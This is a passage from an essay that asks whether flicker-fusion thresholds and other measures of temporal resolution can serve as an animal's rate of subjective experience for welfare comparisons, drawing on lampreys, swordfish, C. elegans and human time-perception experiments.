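A single published CFF value does not show this variation. Donner complains that much of the CFF literature documents light level and temperature inadequately. Healy and colleagues corrected the metabolic rates of their reptiles, amphibians and fish to 25 °C, and found the same pattern when they corrected to 5 or 35 °C, but their methods describe no such correction for CFF. If one laboratory tested *M. praecox* at 9 °C and another at 24 °C, a table of species could list its CFF as either 15 or 31 Hz, and r would be about twice as high with the second value.

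### Light, time of day, drugs and sleepiness

Light, like temperature, changes the flicker threshold within a single animal, partly by making the eye adapt. After a while in bright light, the photoreceptors respond less strongly to each flash and recover sooner. Frog rods keep recovering faster as the background light increases about 100,000-fold. In extremely bright light, cones slow down again. Warming also speeds up the first rise of the response, which light adaptation in vertebrates leaves unchanged.

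The eye also changes with the time of day. In a chapter of Swimmer and Brill's *Sea Turtle and Pelagic Fish Sensory Biology* (2006), Fritsches and Warrant describe recordings from the retinas of yellowfin tuna under the same light by day and by night. At night the retinas were more sensitive to light but followed fast flicker much less well. This preliminary result suggests that the eye keeps a daily rhythm even after removal from the fish. To illustrate the comparisons that CFF makes possible, Rethink Priorities notes that yellowfin tuna score twice as high as loggerhead turtles. The ratio might have been quite different if the tuna had been tested at night.

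Many of the animals in these studies were unconscious. *Effects of temperature and anesthesia on visual temporal resolution in elasmobranch fishes*, a conference abstract about sharks and rays, notes that earlier researchers anaesthetised or paralysed the fish they measured. Warrington and colleagues cite a comparison in which flicker limits from live, anaesthetised animals did not differ significantly from those recorded in eyes removed from the body. This supports using ERG to measure what a retina can do, but makes it harder to draw conclusions about experience, because an anaesthetised animal presumably experiences little or nothing and still has an ERG value similar to that of a removed eye.

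Researchers usually measure a person's CFF by asking what the person sees, so the result can reflect the state of the brain as well as the eye. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines tend to lower CFF by a few hertz and stimulants such as amphetamine tend to raise it, so drug researchers have long used it to test alertness. Fatigue often lowers it too, although less consistently. Doctors use CFF to detect hepatic encephalopathy, a decline in brain function caused by liver disease. Kircheis and colleagues (2002) proposed a cutoff of 39 Hz, below which a patient with cirrhosis probably has the condition.

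These findings are the best evidence that CFF measures something more general than the speed of the retina. A drug that makes a person drowsy slows her reactions and thinking and lowers her flicker threshold. But a drowsy person may also be less careful about reporting a faint flicker. The link between a person's momentary brain state and her temporal resolution is also loose. In a doctoral thesis, Haarlem measured people's peak brainwave frequency and gave them two tests of temporal resolution, CFF and the detection of a short gap between flashes. Brainwave frequency was related to only one of the tests.

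Under the pain formula, if a sedative lowers a patient's threshold from 45 to 40 Hz, her r falls by 11%, and a toothache of the same intensity becomes 11% less bad. By the same reasoning, coffee would make the toothache worse if it raises her threshold. Sedatives may well make pain less bad, but the obvious explanation is that it hurts less or that the patient minds it less, not that her r has fallen.

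Fever warms the whole brain. In 1933 the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his wife, who had influenza, to count off the seconds, and she counted faster when her temperature was higher. Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995) reviewed later experiments and found that people's sense of time usually ran faster when they were warmer than normal and slower when they were colder, as one would expect if warmth speeds up the brain. However, the experiments measured judged duration, and a person who counts too fast does not necessarily experience more in the same amount of time.

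### The dim room

In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Jason Schukraft argues that an animal's momentary CFF cannot be its rate of experience. He imagines following a fly around a bright room with your eyes and then turning down the lights. The fly becomes harder to follow because your flicker threshold has dropped. If your rate of experience had dropped too, the world should seem to run in fast-forward. But the fly does not seem to fly faster, and even if in some sense it does, not everything else changes with it. For instance, the pitch of its buzzing stays the same.

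On Donner's line for human flicker thresholds, cutting the light to a hundredth lowers the threshold by about 34 Hz, from 61 to 27 Hz. If the rate of experience followed the threshold, it would also more than halve, and a hospital could halve its patients' pain by dimming the wards.

The argument relies on introspection, which is fallible, but in this case people can check what they see against what they hear. Darkness slows vision but not hearing, so if slower vision made the world seem sped up, a person would notice that sights and sounds no longer matched. A dark lens over one eye also delays that eye's signals, which makes a pendulum swinging from side to side appear to move in an ellipse. The person's two eyes are then running at slightly different speeds, but she doesn't have two rates of experience.

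That check is missing when everything slows down together. If a person's sight, hearing, thought and memory all ran at half speed, they would have no internal standard for noticing it, although a wall clock would seem to run fast. The dim room is therefore a good argument against inferring r from the state of one sense, but it has little bearing on a creature whose whole nervous system has cooled.

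Schukraft thinks CFF could still be informative because only the maximum matters, meaning the highest threshold an animal reaches in ideal conditions. A person's actual threshold falls when she enters a dark room, but her maximum stays the same, and whatever governs the speed of her experience may also set that maximum. Assuming that species differ in their rate of experience, he gives a 1% chance that CFF correlates with that rate in all conditions and a 55% chance that it does so in ideal ones. He puts the chance that species differ at all at about 70%, so the overall probability that CFF is a rough guide in ideal conditions is 39%.

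### Which maximum?

Ideal conditions for a human mean bright light, since the body supplies the right temperature. Defining them for a lamprey also requires choosing a temperature, which can be done in two ways.

One option is to take the highest value at any temperature the animal can live in. The lamprey *M. praecox* would then have a fixed r of about 42/60 = 0.7 all year round. But the reason for using the maximum was to measure the animal's capacity, and cold lowers the lamprey's capacity itself. A person in a dark room keeps her capacity for fast vision and can show it by switching on a lamp, whereas a lamprey in cold water cannot reach 42 Hz under any lamp.

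The other way is to take the highest value at the animal's present temperature. The rate then no longer depends on light, as Schukraft wants, but it still depends on temperature. An hour of equally intense pain would count twice as much for *M. praecox* at 24 °C as at 9 °C. The cold slows the lamprey's brain and muscles along with its retina, and it is at least plausible that a sluggish animal experiences less in an hour. But a species would no longer have a single rate, so a researcher comparing the welfare of farmed fish would have to know the temperature of the ponds.

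The swordfish is also a problem for this second reading. Suppose its heater failed and its eyes and brain cooled from 21 to 6 °C. Its flicker limit would fall 20-fold, and so would its r. If the processes in its brain have a Q10 of 2 to 3, they would slow only 3- to 5-fold over those 15 degrees. CFF would then exaggerate the change four- to sevenfold, even if experience slows exactly as much as the brain does. That Q10 is an assumption, but it would have to be as extreme as the retina's for the two slowdowns to match. A defender could make r proportional to a less steep function of CFF, but would then need a reason for choosing that function other than that it gives believable numbers.

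### Warming one organ and slowing a whole process

A swordfish keeps its head warmer than the rest of its body. Without this heating, the whole animal would be sluggish. *The effects of temperature on the proxies of visual detection* describes several groups of tunas, sharks and mackerel that evolved ways to keep parts of the head warm, and the opah, a large ocean fish that warms its whole body by constantly beating its pectoral fins. Whether an animal warms one organ or its whole body matters for the rate of experience. Speeding up one organ in an otherwise unchanged animal is much like turning on a light, in that it may raise flicker fusion frequency without speeding up experience as a whole.

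Long and Fee (2008) slowed the song of zebra finches by cooling a brain area called HVC with a small device fixed over it. The song is short and nearly the same each time. Cooling HVC slowed it by up to 45%, stretching the syllables and the gaps between them together and changing the sounds themselves only slightly. Cooling RA, the next area along the pathway from brain to voice, had no observable effect on the timing. Long and Fee inferred that activity within HVC sets the pace of the song.

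There is no reason to think that the finch's experience slows down along with its song. The rest of its brain is at the normal temperature, and its ears work normally when it hears its own slow song. Treating the song's tempo as the bird's rate of experience would be the same mistake as treating a person's flicker fusion threshold in a dark room as that person's rate of experience.

Tang and colleagues (2010) came closer to changing the speed of a whole process. They studied the pyloric rhythm of the crab *Cancer borealis*, in which three groups of nerve cells fire in a repeating sequence to drive part of the animal's stomach. Warming the nerve cells from 7 to 23 °C made the rhythm about four times faster, with a Q10 of about 2.3, but each group kept almost exactly its place in the cycle. A group that begins to fire 40% of the way through a one-second cycle in the cold would still begin about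 40% of the way through a quarter-second cycle in the warm.

This is about the closest thing in biology to raising a computer's clock speed, because the same sequence happens in the same proportions in a quarter of the time. The proportions hold even though the parts don't speed up equally. Tang and colleagues measured Q10 values from 1.8 to 4 in the cell properties and electrical currents that determine when one of the groups fires. When they simulated more than a thousand versions of the cells, many did not speed up steadily with temperature, and the cells kept their place in the cycle more easily when the Q10 values were close to 2. The even speeding-up therefore seems to depend on a match between the parts, which evolution may have favoured in an animal that has to digest in both warm and cold water. An emulation needs no such match, since the program computes every process in the same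 simulated time.

If cold slowed a whole animal as evenly as this, the pain formula would treat two kinds of pain differently. Suppose cooling halves the speed of every process in a fish, including the one by which it loses consciousness out of water. The fish then stays conscious for twenty minutes instead of ten, but its r has also halved, so the total is unchanged. But a hook that stays in its mouth for an hour of clock time counts for half as much as it would in the warm. Anyone who finds the second result hard to believe has a reason to doubt that r should multiply clock time, even when the slowing is perfectly even.

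The pyloric rhythm comes from a few dozen nerve cells that control a stomach, and nobody has shown that an entire brain slows down as evenly. Measurements of the eyes suggest that different tissues may slow by different amounts. The Q10 is 1.4 in one lamprey's retina and 7.4 in the swordfish's, which is hard to reconcile with a single factor for all nervous systems.

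## The nematode: temporal resolution without image-forming vision

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria, has no eyes and so no flicker threshold like the swordfish's. Biologists know its nervous system better than any other animal's. It has 302 neurons, and *Effect of Temperature Pre-Exposure on the Locomotion and Chemotaxis of C. elegans* notes that researchers have described the shape and connections of every one. If the rate of experience r could be worked out from a nervous system, the worm's would be the easiest to try.

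### A flicker test for a worm

Blue or ultraviolet light makes the worm back away and stop feeding, though its light-sensitive cells form no image. An experimenter could compare a flickering lamp with a steady one of the same average brightness, and raise the frequency until both drove the worm away equally well. But that frequency would only describe a slow avoidance response. Similarly, a person lying face down on a beach would feel only steady warmth on her back if clouds crossed the sun ten times a second, but we wouldn't infer from this that her experience runs slowly.

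In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft argues that CFF is probably informative only for species that live in fairly bright places, rely heavily on vision and behave flexibly. The worm fails at least the first two conditions. A low flicker limit would therefore not be evidence that its subjective experience is slow, and r has to be estimated from some other measure.

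Most neurons in a human brain send spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals instead, with a voltage that rises and falls smoothly, so counting spikes would not work as a substitute measure in those neurons. Temporal resolution can still be measured in cells that use graded signals, such as the cones in a human eye.

### Following a smell

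The worm navigates largely by sensing chemicals. *Chemosensory signal transduction in Caenorhabditis elegans* lists 32 presumed chemosensory neurons, about a tenth of the worm's total. They include the AWC pair, which detects attractive odours, and the ASH pair, which detects harmful substances.

Kato, Xu and colleagues (2014) ran the closest equivalent to a flicker test, reported in *Temporal responses of C. elegans chemosensory neurons are preserved in behavioral dynamics*. They switched odours on and off in rapid sequences, including one-second pulses, and recorded calcium levels in the neurons, which rise when a neuron is active. The neuron AWC followed the odour with sub-second precision. The neuron ASH added up harmful signals over several seconds, and the worm fled when they reached a threshold.

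They found that a simple equation describes both neurons fairly well:

response(t) = ∫ K(s) × c(t − s) ds

Here c is the concentration of the odour, s is how long ago the worm encountered it, and K(s) is the weight given to the concentration s seconds ago. K has two phases, one positive and one negative. If they cancel exactly, a steady odour produces no response and the neuron reacts only to change. The width of K limits how fast a change the neuron can follow. A broad K, like that of ASH, blurs quick pulses together.

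Kato and colleagues also showed that this timing affects behaviour. A calcium channel mutation altered both the temporal filter in the ASH neuron and the worm's avoidance, on similar timescales. In one respect this is better evidence than an electroretinogram, which gives only an upper limit on the temporal resolution the animal can use.

How quickly a worm responds to an odour can depend on whether the concentration is rising or falling. *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans* reports experiments in which worms met a repellent odour whose concentration rose or fell at different rates. The ASH neurons reacted quickly whenever it rose, and the worms turned. Another pair of neurons, AWB, gradually added up the fall in concentration and suppressed turning only after a delay. This makes sense for an animal that should change course at once when conditions worsen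 but wait for good evidence that they are improving.

### Touch and spikes

Researchers often study touch in worms whose touch neurons respond to light, so that they can deliver an exact pattern of artificial touches with a lamp. They play a random pattern, note each time the worm reverses or speeds up, and average the stretches of pattern that came just before these responses. The average is a filter like K, but for behaviour. Porto, Giblin and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Reverse-Correlation Analysis of the Mechanosensation Circuit and Behavior in C. elegans* to compare gentle and harsh touch, and the filters could predict what the worms did.

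Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation*, found that the worm's response to touch depends on features of the signal that extend over many seconds, such as its total and rate of change. The response also depends on what the worm is doing, and turning worms ignored every touch signal the experimenters tried. A behavioural test of temporal resolution would therefore detect none in a turning worm.

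The worm's spikes are a recent discovery. In 2018 Liu, Kidd and colleagues reported that AWA, another odour-sensing neuron, fires all-or-none spikes in response to an electric current or an odour. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* reports that two motor neurons, AVL and DVB, also spike. Their spikes follow a pacemaker in the gut and drive defecation roughly every 45 seconds, a rhythm that is not a plausible rate of experience.

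The firing rate of a sensory neuron is a more plausible basis for comparing the worm's rate of experience with a human's, but there is no obvious human rate to use, since some neurons in the human brain fire less than once a second and others can fire hundreds of times a second. Rethink Priorities considers firing rates a poor proxy even among mammals, partly because they differ between parts of the same brain. A spike is also an event in a single cell, and the worm's other neurons may work at a quite different pace.

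### Head swings and reversals

A worm crawling on a gel swings its head from side to side, completing a full cycle roughly every two seconds. Each swing exposes the AWC neuron to a rise and fall in odour concentration, and the neuron's response tracks these changes. The head swing is in effect the worm's sniff. According to Neuroscience News' *50-Millisecond Brain Filter That Decodes Odors*, a human sniff takes one to three seconds, so the two take about the same time.

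In water the same worm thrashes at about two cycles a second. Its r would quadruple when it rained.

The worm also reverses and sets off in a new direction, perhaps twice a minute when it is searching for food. The closest human equivalent may be a shift of gaze, which people make about three times a second. By this comparison, the worm is about 90 times slower than a human.

### What calcium can show

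Researchers can record most of the worm's brain at once by giving its neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises. Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) recorded about a hundred neurons this way in worms that were held still. Much of the activity moved together through a repeating cycle that matched the commands for crawling forward, reversing and turning. Each cycle took roughly a minute.

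The method could not have shown a fast pace even if there was one. After a burst of activity the glow takes time to fade, often a second or more when the protein sits in the cell's nucleus. If it fades exponentially with a time constant τ, a fluctuation at frequency f appears in the recording at this fraction of its real size:

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

With τ at one second, a fluctuation that repeats every minute keeps more than 99% of its size. One that repeats once a second keeps 16%, and one that repeats five times a second keeps 3%, which would easily disappear into the noise. The microscope also scans the brain only about three times a second, so it cannot correctly represent anything faster than 1.5 Hz. Kato, Xu and colleagues also measured AWC through calcium, so the neuron may follow odours faster than their recordings indicate.

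### One worm, eight ratios

The table turns these measures into ratios. It uses 5 seconds where the experimenters reported only "several" and 10 where they reported only "many". The human figures are rough too, and they come from different kinds of test.

| Measure in the worm | Worm | Human comparison | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an odour (AWC) | Pulses of 1 s | Order of two odours 60 ms apart | 0.06 or more |
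| Adding up harmful signals (ASH) | 5 s | Repeated painful pulses build up if no more than 3 s apart | 0.6 |
| Response to touch | 10 s | Two taps 25 ms apart feel separate | 0.0025 |
| Head swing, crawling | 2 s | A sniff of 2 s | 1 |
| Head swing, swimming | 0.5 s | A sniff of 2 s | 4 |
| Reversals | Every 30 s | A shift of gaze every 0.33 s | 0.01 |
| Whole-brain cycle | 60 s | An alpha wave in the brain's electrical activity, 0.1 s | 0.002 |
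| Whole-brain cycle | 60 s | A slow wave in blood-oxygen brain scans, about 30 s | 0.5 |
| Spikes in AWA | Present | No comparable limit | None |

The highest ratio is about 2,400 times the lowest. Ten minutes of pain in a worm, if worms feel pain, would count as one second of equally intense human pain by the lowest ratio and as forty minutes by the highest. Rethink Priorities expects animals to lie within a factor of ten of humans in either direction, but four of the eight ratios are below that range.

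Much of the spread in these ratios comes from the human measurements. The two whole-brain rows use the same worm recording, but they differ 300-fold because one divides it by an electrical rhythm and the other by a slow change in blood oxygen. Blood oxygen is arguably the fairer comparison because, like the worm recording, it is a slow, indirect signal, but the resulting ratio of 0.5 may reflect little more than the slowness of the two instruments. The odour ratio also depends on the method used to measure humans. Its 60 milliseconds come from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), who built a device that could release two odours in quick succession within one sniff. Before such devices existed, a researcher might reasonably have used the length of a sniff instead, which would have made the worm's ratio about 2.

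Averaging the eight ratios doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result depends on the choice of mean. The ordinary mean is about 0.8, mostly because of the swimming worm. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 0.09. The ten minutes therefore count as nearly eight minutes with the ordinary mean and less than one with the geometric mean.

### Animals that smell fast

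Besides the worm, CFF can mislead about the many animals that have working eyes but rely mainly on other senses. Rethink Priorities mentions bats, which hunt by hearing, and guinea pigs and rats, which depend on smell and whiskers.

Smell can be a fast sense, though it seems slow to humans because we take in odours one sniff at a time. Outdoors, wind breaks an odour into thin strands, so an animal moving through it meets very brief pulses. Their timing can indicate whether two odours share a source, since odours from one source tend to arrive together and odours from separate sources arrive at slightly different moments. Rethink Priorities describes a wind-tunnel experiment by Sehdev and colleagues in which fruit flies did not approach a mixture of an attractive and a repellent odour when the two arrived together, but did when one arrived 33 milliseconds before the other. In a similar test,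 honeybees needed a gap of only 6 milliseconds. Szyszka, Gerkin and colleagues (2014) recorded from insect antennae and found that they could follow odour pulses at more than 100 Hz.

Ackels, Erskine and colleagues (2021) trained mice to tell whether two odours were fluctuating together or in alternation, and the mice succeeded at up to 40 Hz. One cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 milliseconds, which gives a ratio of 2.4 against the human 60 milliseconds. Sniffing rate, at 250 to 500 milliseconds a sniff, gives mice a ratio of 4 to 8. The brown rat's flicker threshold gives a ratio of 0.65. None of these tests exactly matches its human equivalent, but rodents are slower than humans by eye and faster by nose, so a researcher who knew only their CFF would wrongly expect them to be slower by smell too.

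### Do the senses agree?

The choice of sense would matter much less if a creature with one fast sense generally had other fast senses. Schukraft cites some evidence that fast senses go together, though he knows of no systematic study across species. Songbirds have fine temporal resolution in both sight and hearing. Insects tend to be fast in sight and smell, and crustaceans slow in both. An American lobster's sense of smell is three to five times slower than that of two moths.

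A shared pace of experience is only one possible explanation for such agreement. Because a flying insect moves quickly, the images and odours it encounters both change quickly, and natural selection could have improved the temporal resolution of each sense separately. Rodents are a useful test because their eyes and noses face different demands, and in rodents the two measures disagree.

In humans, the main evidence for agreement between the senses is the temporal-order threshold, the shortest gap between two stimuli at which a person can usually say which came first. In the 1950s and 1960s, Hirsh and Sherrick found a threshold of about 20 milliseconds for sight, hearing and touch, and for pairs such as a light and a sound. They suggested that the brain has a central mechanism for ordering events. Schukraft quotes a 2006 paper by Fink and colleagues, which reports that earlier studies had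 found roughly the same values for all three senses.

In *Stimulus-dependent processing of temporal order* (2006), Fink and colleagues compared how people judge the order of clicks, tones, colours and positions. They concluded that a central mechanism could explain the results for clicks, colours and positions, but that the brain handles the order of two different tones separately. Clicks and tones are both heard, so this counts against assigning a single temporal resolution to each sense, or to each person.

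On other tasks, the senses have different thresholds. When people only have to notice that two events were not simultaneous, *Event timing in human vision* gives thresholds of 2 to 3 milliseconds for clicks in different ears, 20 to 30 for touch and 50 to 60 for sight, about twenty times the threshold for hearing. This is consistent with Hirsh and Sherrick, because people can notice that two clicks were separate without knowing which came first.

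Even for judgments of order, the agreement may be partly an artefact. In *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, Kelber and Ulrich (2026) point out that a measured threshold combines the brain's limit in comparing arrival times with the variable delay before each signal arrives. They asked people to answer "first", "second" or "simultaneous", which yields two curves. If the delays are independent of the brain's limit, they cancel out when the distance between the curves is calculated.

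Five people did 20,000 trials each. The central limit averaged 25 milliseconds for two flashes and 100 milliseconds for a flash and a click. It was higher for the flash and click in all five people, and the gap did not disappear with practice. In another experiment, with ten people, dim lights and soft sounds generally gave higher limits than bright lights and loud sounds. Although the first experiment had only five people, the amount of data on each makes chance an unlikely explanation. If humans have a central clock that sets the pace of all their senses, this method should have given the same limit in each condition.

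### Choosing a measure

A researcher who wants a single r for the worm needs a reason for her choice that does not depend on the number it gives. Relevance to pain is one such reason, because r is supposed to multiply pain. By that standard, ASH, which detects harmful stimuli, is a better choice than head swings, and the worm's ratio is about 0.6. But the several seconds are the time ASH takes to build up its response. A smoke detector with a slow sensor goes off late, but its alarm does not sound less per minute once it starts. Similarly, the delay in ASH affects when the worm flees but need not affect how much it feels while it is in danger, if it feels anything.

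Agreement between unrelated measures, which Rethink Priorities recommends looking for, would be another good reason. If touch, smell and movement had all put the worm near 0.1, a common pace would be a fair explanation. The measures in the table don't agree even roughly.

The best reason to treat a measure as evidence of subjective time would be that, as Mogensen proposes, the same measure changes in people when time feels slower to them. In a worm, there might be no such measure to take. If the relevant variable in humans turned out to be the speed of thought, for instance, it is unclear what an experimenter would measure in 302 neurons.

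None of the candidates is evidence that the worm is conscious, any more than a high-speed camera's frame rate is evidence that the camera is. Rethink Priorities notes that a person pulls her hand off a hot stove before she feels the pain, so a fast, well-timed escape can happen without any experience. Recent work shows that the worm's movements are more organised than a simple reflex. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes how about ten neurons act in sequence as the worm detects a smell, selects an angle, reverses and turns, with the chemical tyramine coordinating them. The outlet calls the worms "intentional" navigators, but a self-steering vacuum cleaner also selects angles, and the term here describes only how the worms control their movement.

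If the worm has a 1% chance of being conscious, its ten minutes of pain have the same expected weight as between 0.01 and 24 seconds of human pain, before adjusting for how intense a worm's pain might be.

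## The free fall: perceived duration without sharper vision

People who survive a car crash or a bad fall often report that it happened in slow motion. These reports allow a test of flicker fusion frequency as a guide to the rate of experience r without comparing species. If a person's temporal resolution improves whenever time seems to slow down, the two may have a common cause. If it doesn't, a flycatcher's fast vision is weaker evidence that its experience runs fast. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, looked for such an improvement in volunteers they dropped from a tower.

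### A number too fast to read

The volunteers fell backwards for 31 metres at an amusement park in Dallas and landed in a net after 2.49 seconds. Each wore a display on the forearm that showed a random two-digit number in dots of light, alternating with its negative, in which the lit and unlit dots were swapped. The number is easy to read when the two images alternate slowly. When they alternate fast enough, the visual system merges them and every dot looks equally bright, so the number disappears. The speed at which this happens is a measure of temporal resolution. Because volunteers have to read the number correctly, merely thinking that they see better doesn't improve their results, as it could if they were asked whether a lamp was flickering.

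Before the fall, the experimenters found each person's limit by shortening the period of the alternation 6 milliseconds at a time until she failed to read the display three times in a row. The limit averaged 47.4 milliseconds for 13 people by day and 33.4 milliseconds for 7 people at night. During the fall, the period was 6 milliseconds shorter than the wearer's limit, so she could read the display only if her vision had sped up.

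Seven of the volunteers also provided an estimate of how much their vision should speed up. After watching somebody else fall, each imagined falling and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch. After their own fall, they timed that fall from memory in the same way. The average rose from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds, an increase of 36%.

For the average daytime volunteer, the display had a period of 41.4 milliseconds. Vision 36% faster would have lowered her limit from 47.4 to 47.4 / 1.36 = 34.9 milliseconds, making the number readable. Stetson and colleagues calculated that with vision that fast, the volunteers should have scored 79% on average, counting 100% for reading both digits and 50% for one. They scored far lower, and no better than a control group that took the same test on the ground. Both groups scored above the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because of practice, or because a jerk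 of the wrist separated the two images slightly.

A falling volunteer would have r = 1.36 if the stopwatch gave the rate of experience, and r = 1 if reading the digits gave it. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that a frightened brain works like a high-speed camera, taking in more of everything per second so that the whole scene slows down. It does not rule out an improvement of less than about 15%, which would still have left the average daytime volunteer unable to read the display.

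Stetson and colleagues speculate that fear may have laid down richer memories of the fall, which the volunteers later took as a sign that it had lasted longer. If so, they judged the fall to be longer afterward but did not feel it as longer while it was happening, and any pain during it would have been no worse as a result.

### Did time slow down for the volunteers?

The 36% figure is weak. It comes from seven people, and the experimenters reported p < 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase. A two-tailed test would have doubled the p-value. Participants' estimates were 13% shorter than the real fall when they imagined it and 19% longer when they remembered it, so about 40% of the increase corrects an initial underestimate.

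The philosopher Valtteri Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, suggests ordinary reasons for that underestimate. Before doing a task, people tend to underestimate how long it will take. They also give shorter estimates when they imagine a clock further away, and the volunteers had just watched someone fall from a distance.

His more serious objection is that time may not have slowed down for the volunteers at all. The experimenters do not report asking them whether it did. They wanted to explain accounts from people in sudden danger of death, but the volunteers had chosen to jump, and those who estimated the duration had seen someone else land safely. The 36% expansion was also far smaller than the roughly hundredfold expansion described by one survivor, who said that a few seconds felt like five minutes, although Arstila doubts that anyone should take this literally.

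If time did not slow down for the volunteers, their digit scores would be expected to stay the same, and the experiment shows nothing about accidents. But ethics committees would not approve an experiment much more frightening than a safe fall. Other research gives some support to the theory that fear makes people overestimate durations. *The mind's clock in sport* describes a study by Campbell and Bryant in which novice skydivers who reported more fear remembered the jump as longer, while those who reported more excitement remembered it as shorter. These estimates were also retrospective, so they don't show whether the jump felt long at the time.

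### A picture that seems to last longer

The other main evidence against a single speed of experience is an illusion that Lee uses in his argument, and it doesn't depend on fear. An unexpected item in a series, the oddball, seems to last longer than the others. In *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) showed six people series of nine photographs, each shown for half a second, with an oddball somewhere between the fifth and the eighth. The oddball seemed to last 12% longer on average.

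They then asked whether everything else slowed down with it. In one test, a 391 Hz beep accompanied the ordinary photographs, and a beep that could be slightly higher or lower accompanied the oddball. If the oddball slowed all of experience by 12%, a 391 Hz beep during the oddball should have sounded like one of about 349 Hz, two semitones lower. The six people compared the beeps accurately. Another six had no trouble judging photographs that flickered at about 10 Hz, which should have seemed like 8.9 Hz.

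The unchanged pitch is compatible with a change in the brain's overall pace. Pariyadath and Eagleman note that the inner ear fixes pitch before the signal reaches the brain, so if a brain sped up while its ears stayed the same, the ears would still send the same pitch signal. The same applies to the fly whose buzzing keeps its pitch in Schukraft's dim room. The flicker result is better evidence, because 10 flashes a second are slow enough for a person to notice their spacing, but the test would probably have missed a change of only a few percent.

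Fear didn't increase the illusion. Oddballs seemed 10% longer when they were pictures of sharks, snakes or pointed guns, and 11% longer when they were neutral. This counts against the idea that alarm speeds up an internal clock, though a frightening photograph is a mild threat compared with a fall.

The predictability of the pictures does seem to matter. The first picture in a series also seems longer than its repetitions, and this effect disappears when all the pictures differ. It returns with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which look different but are easy to predict. Pariyadath and Eagleman therefore suggest that the oddball may seem about as long as it really is, while the repetitions seem too short because nerve cells respond less to a picture that has just been shown. The cause is still disputed, and *The perceived duration of expected events* cites later work that casts doubt on whether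 predictability has such a general effect.

Both descriptions fit the data equally well. A person can report that one picture seemed to last 12% longer than another, but not which duration they perceived correctly. This gap in the evidence is much wider in comparisons between two species.

### Visible flicker and the moment before a reach

Two experiments do link perceived duration to vision. In *How Long Depends on How Fast*, Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013) fitted 30 people with goggles that flashed light into both eyes, and asked which of two lights lasted longer. One flashed at 166 Hz, which everybody saw as steady, and the other at one of eleven frequencies. A light that flickered at 4 Hz for 2 seconds seemed to last as long as a steady light of 2.7 seconds.

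The overestimate shrank as the flicker got faster, from 0.66 seconds at 4 Hz to 0.50 at 16 Hz and 0.19 at 42 Hz, and it vanished above each person's own flicker fusion threshold. As in Herrmann's experiment, many people's brains still followed flicker that was too fast for them to see, but only flicker they consciously saw made the light seem longer. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the steady light compared with itself came out 0.22 seconds too short instead of zero.

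A pied flycatcher presumably sees flicker at 100 Hz where a human sees a steady lamp, so if birds are subject to the same illusion, the lamp may seem to last longer to the bird. But the illusion depends on the lamp, so it gives no reason to think that the sight of a branch or a pain lasts longer for the bird. If each visible flash added to experienced time, faster visible flicker should have made the light seem to last even longer, but Herbst and colleagues found the opposite. The effect may not even generalise from sight to hearing, as *Opposite Distortions in Interval Timing Perception for Visual and Auditory Stimuli* reports.

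The experiment most favourable to a common pace, *Ready steady slow* (Hagura, Kanai and colleagues, 2012), examined the moment before a movement. It started from tennis and baseball players' claim that the ball slows down before they hit it. Volunteers watched a white disc for 0.7 to 1.6 seconds. When it turned hollow, they either reached out to touch the screen as fast as they could or kept a finger on a key. The disc seemed to last 85 milliseconds longer when they were preparing to reach. Preparing to identify a letter had no such effect. When a tilted line showed them which way to reach, the disc seemed to last 68 milliseconds longer than when they did not know the direction in advance.

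Two further tests are closer to the question of temporal resolution:

- Twelve people judged the speed of a light that flickered at 3 to 12 Hz. It seemed 0.14 Hz slower while they prepared to reach. Attention would probably not explain this, since attending to a flickering light usually makes it seem faster.
- Eleven people looked for a C or a G in a rapid stream of letters, each visible for about 35 milliseconds. In the last 300 milliseconds before the reach, they found it 7.2 percentage points more often than people who were not going to move. Part of the gap arose because performance without a reach got worse towards the end of the stream.

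The letter test can't be an effect of memory, because people can't later remember a letter they missed. So in this case time seems longer and people do take in more of a fast stream. But the sizes of the effects do not fit a single clock. The discs lasted 1.15 seconds on average, so the 85-millisecond expansion is 7%. The flicker averaged 7.7 Hz, so the 0.14 Hz slowing is 2%. If one clock governed both, the flicker should have seemed to slow by about 0.5 Hz. Hagura and colleagues reply that judgments of duration and frequency are not interchangeable, and that what matters is that both changed in the same direction.

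The results also come from small groups, with p-values of 0.039 for the flicker and 0.014 for the letters. *Perceptual lengthening of visual time throughout learning of hand-reaching actions* describes a newer experiment that reproduced the longer duration when people could plan the reach in advance. The flicker and letter results matter more for the rate of experience, and they also need to be replicated.

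### Faster thought with the same eyes

The volunteers on the tower could not read faster-changing digits, but they may have been thinking faster. Survivors of accidents often report this. The psychiatrists Noyes and Kletti surveyed 85 survivors, of whom 75% said that time had slowed and 68% that their thoughts had sped up. A jet pilot whose aircraft launched badly recalled running through more than a dozen necessary actions in about three seconds.

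Arstila proposes that this is why time seems to slow down. In his theory, sudden danger causes the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, to release noradrenaline over much of the brain within a fraction of a second, which speeds up attention, decisions and thought. Faster thought alone would not make the world look slow, just as a runner on an unfamiliar route can't tell from her high heart rate whether she is running fast or is out of shape. So Arstila adds that people have a background sense of how much they normally think while a given amount happens, and notice when the proportion changes.

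Suppose a person normally has two distinct thoughts a second, and her car skids for three seconds. She would usually have six thoughts in that time. If her thinking doubles in speed, she has twelve, as many as she normally has in six seconds, and the skid seems to happen at half speed. This calculation doesn't involve the rate at which her eyes can follow a flicker, so the display on the tower would stay unreadable even if the fall felt slow.

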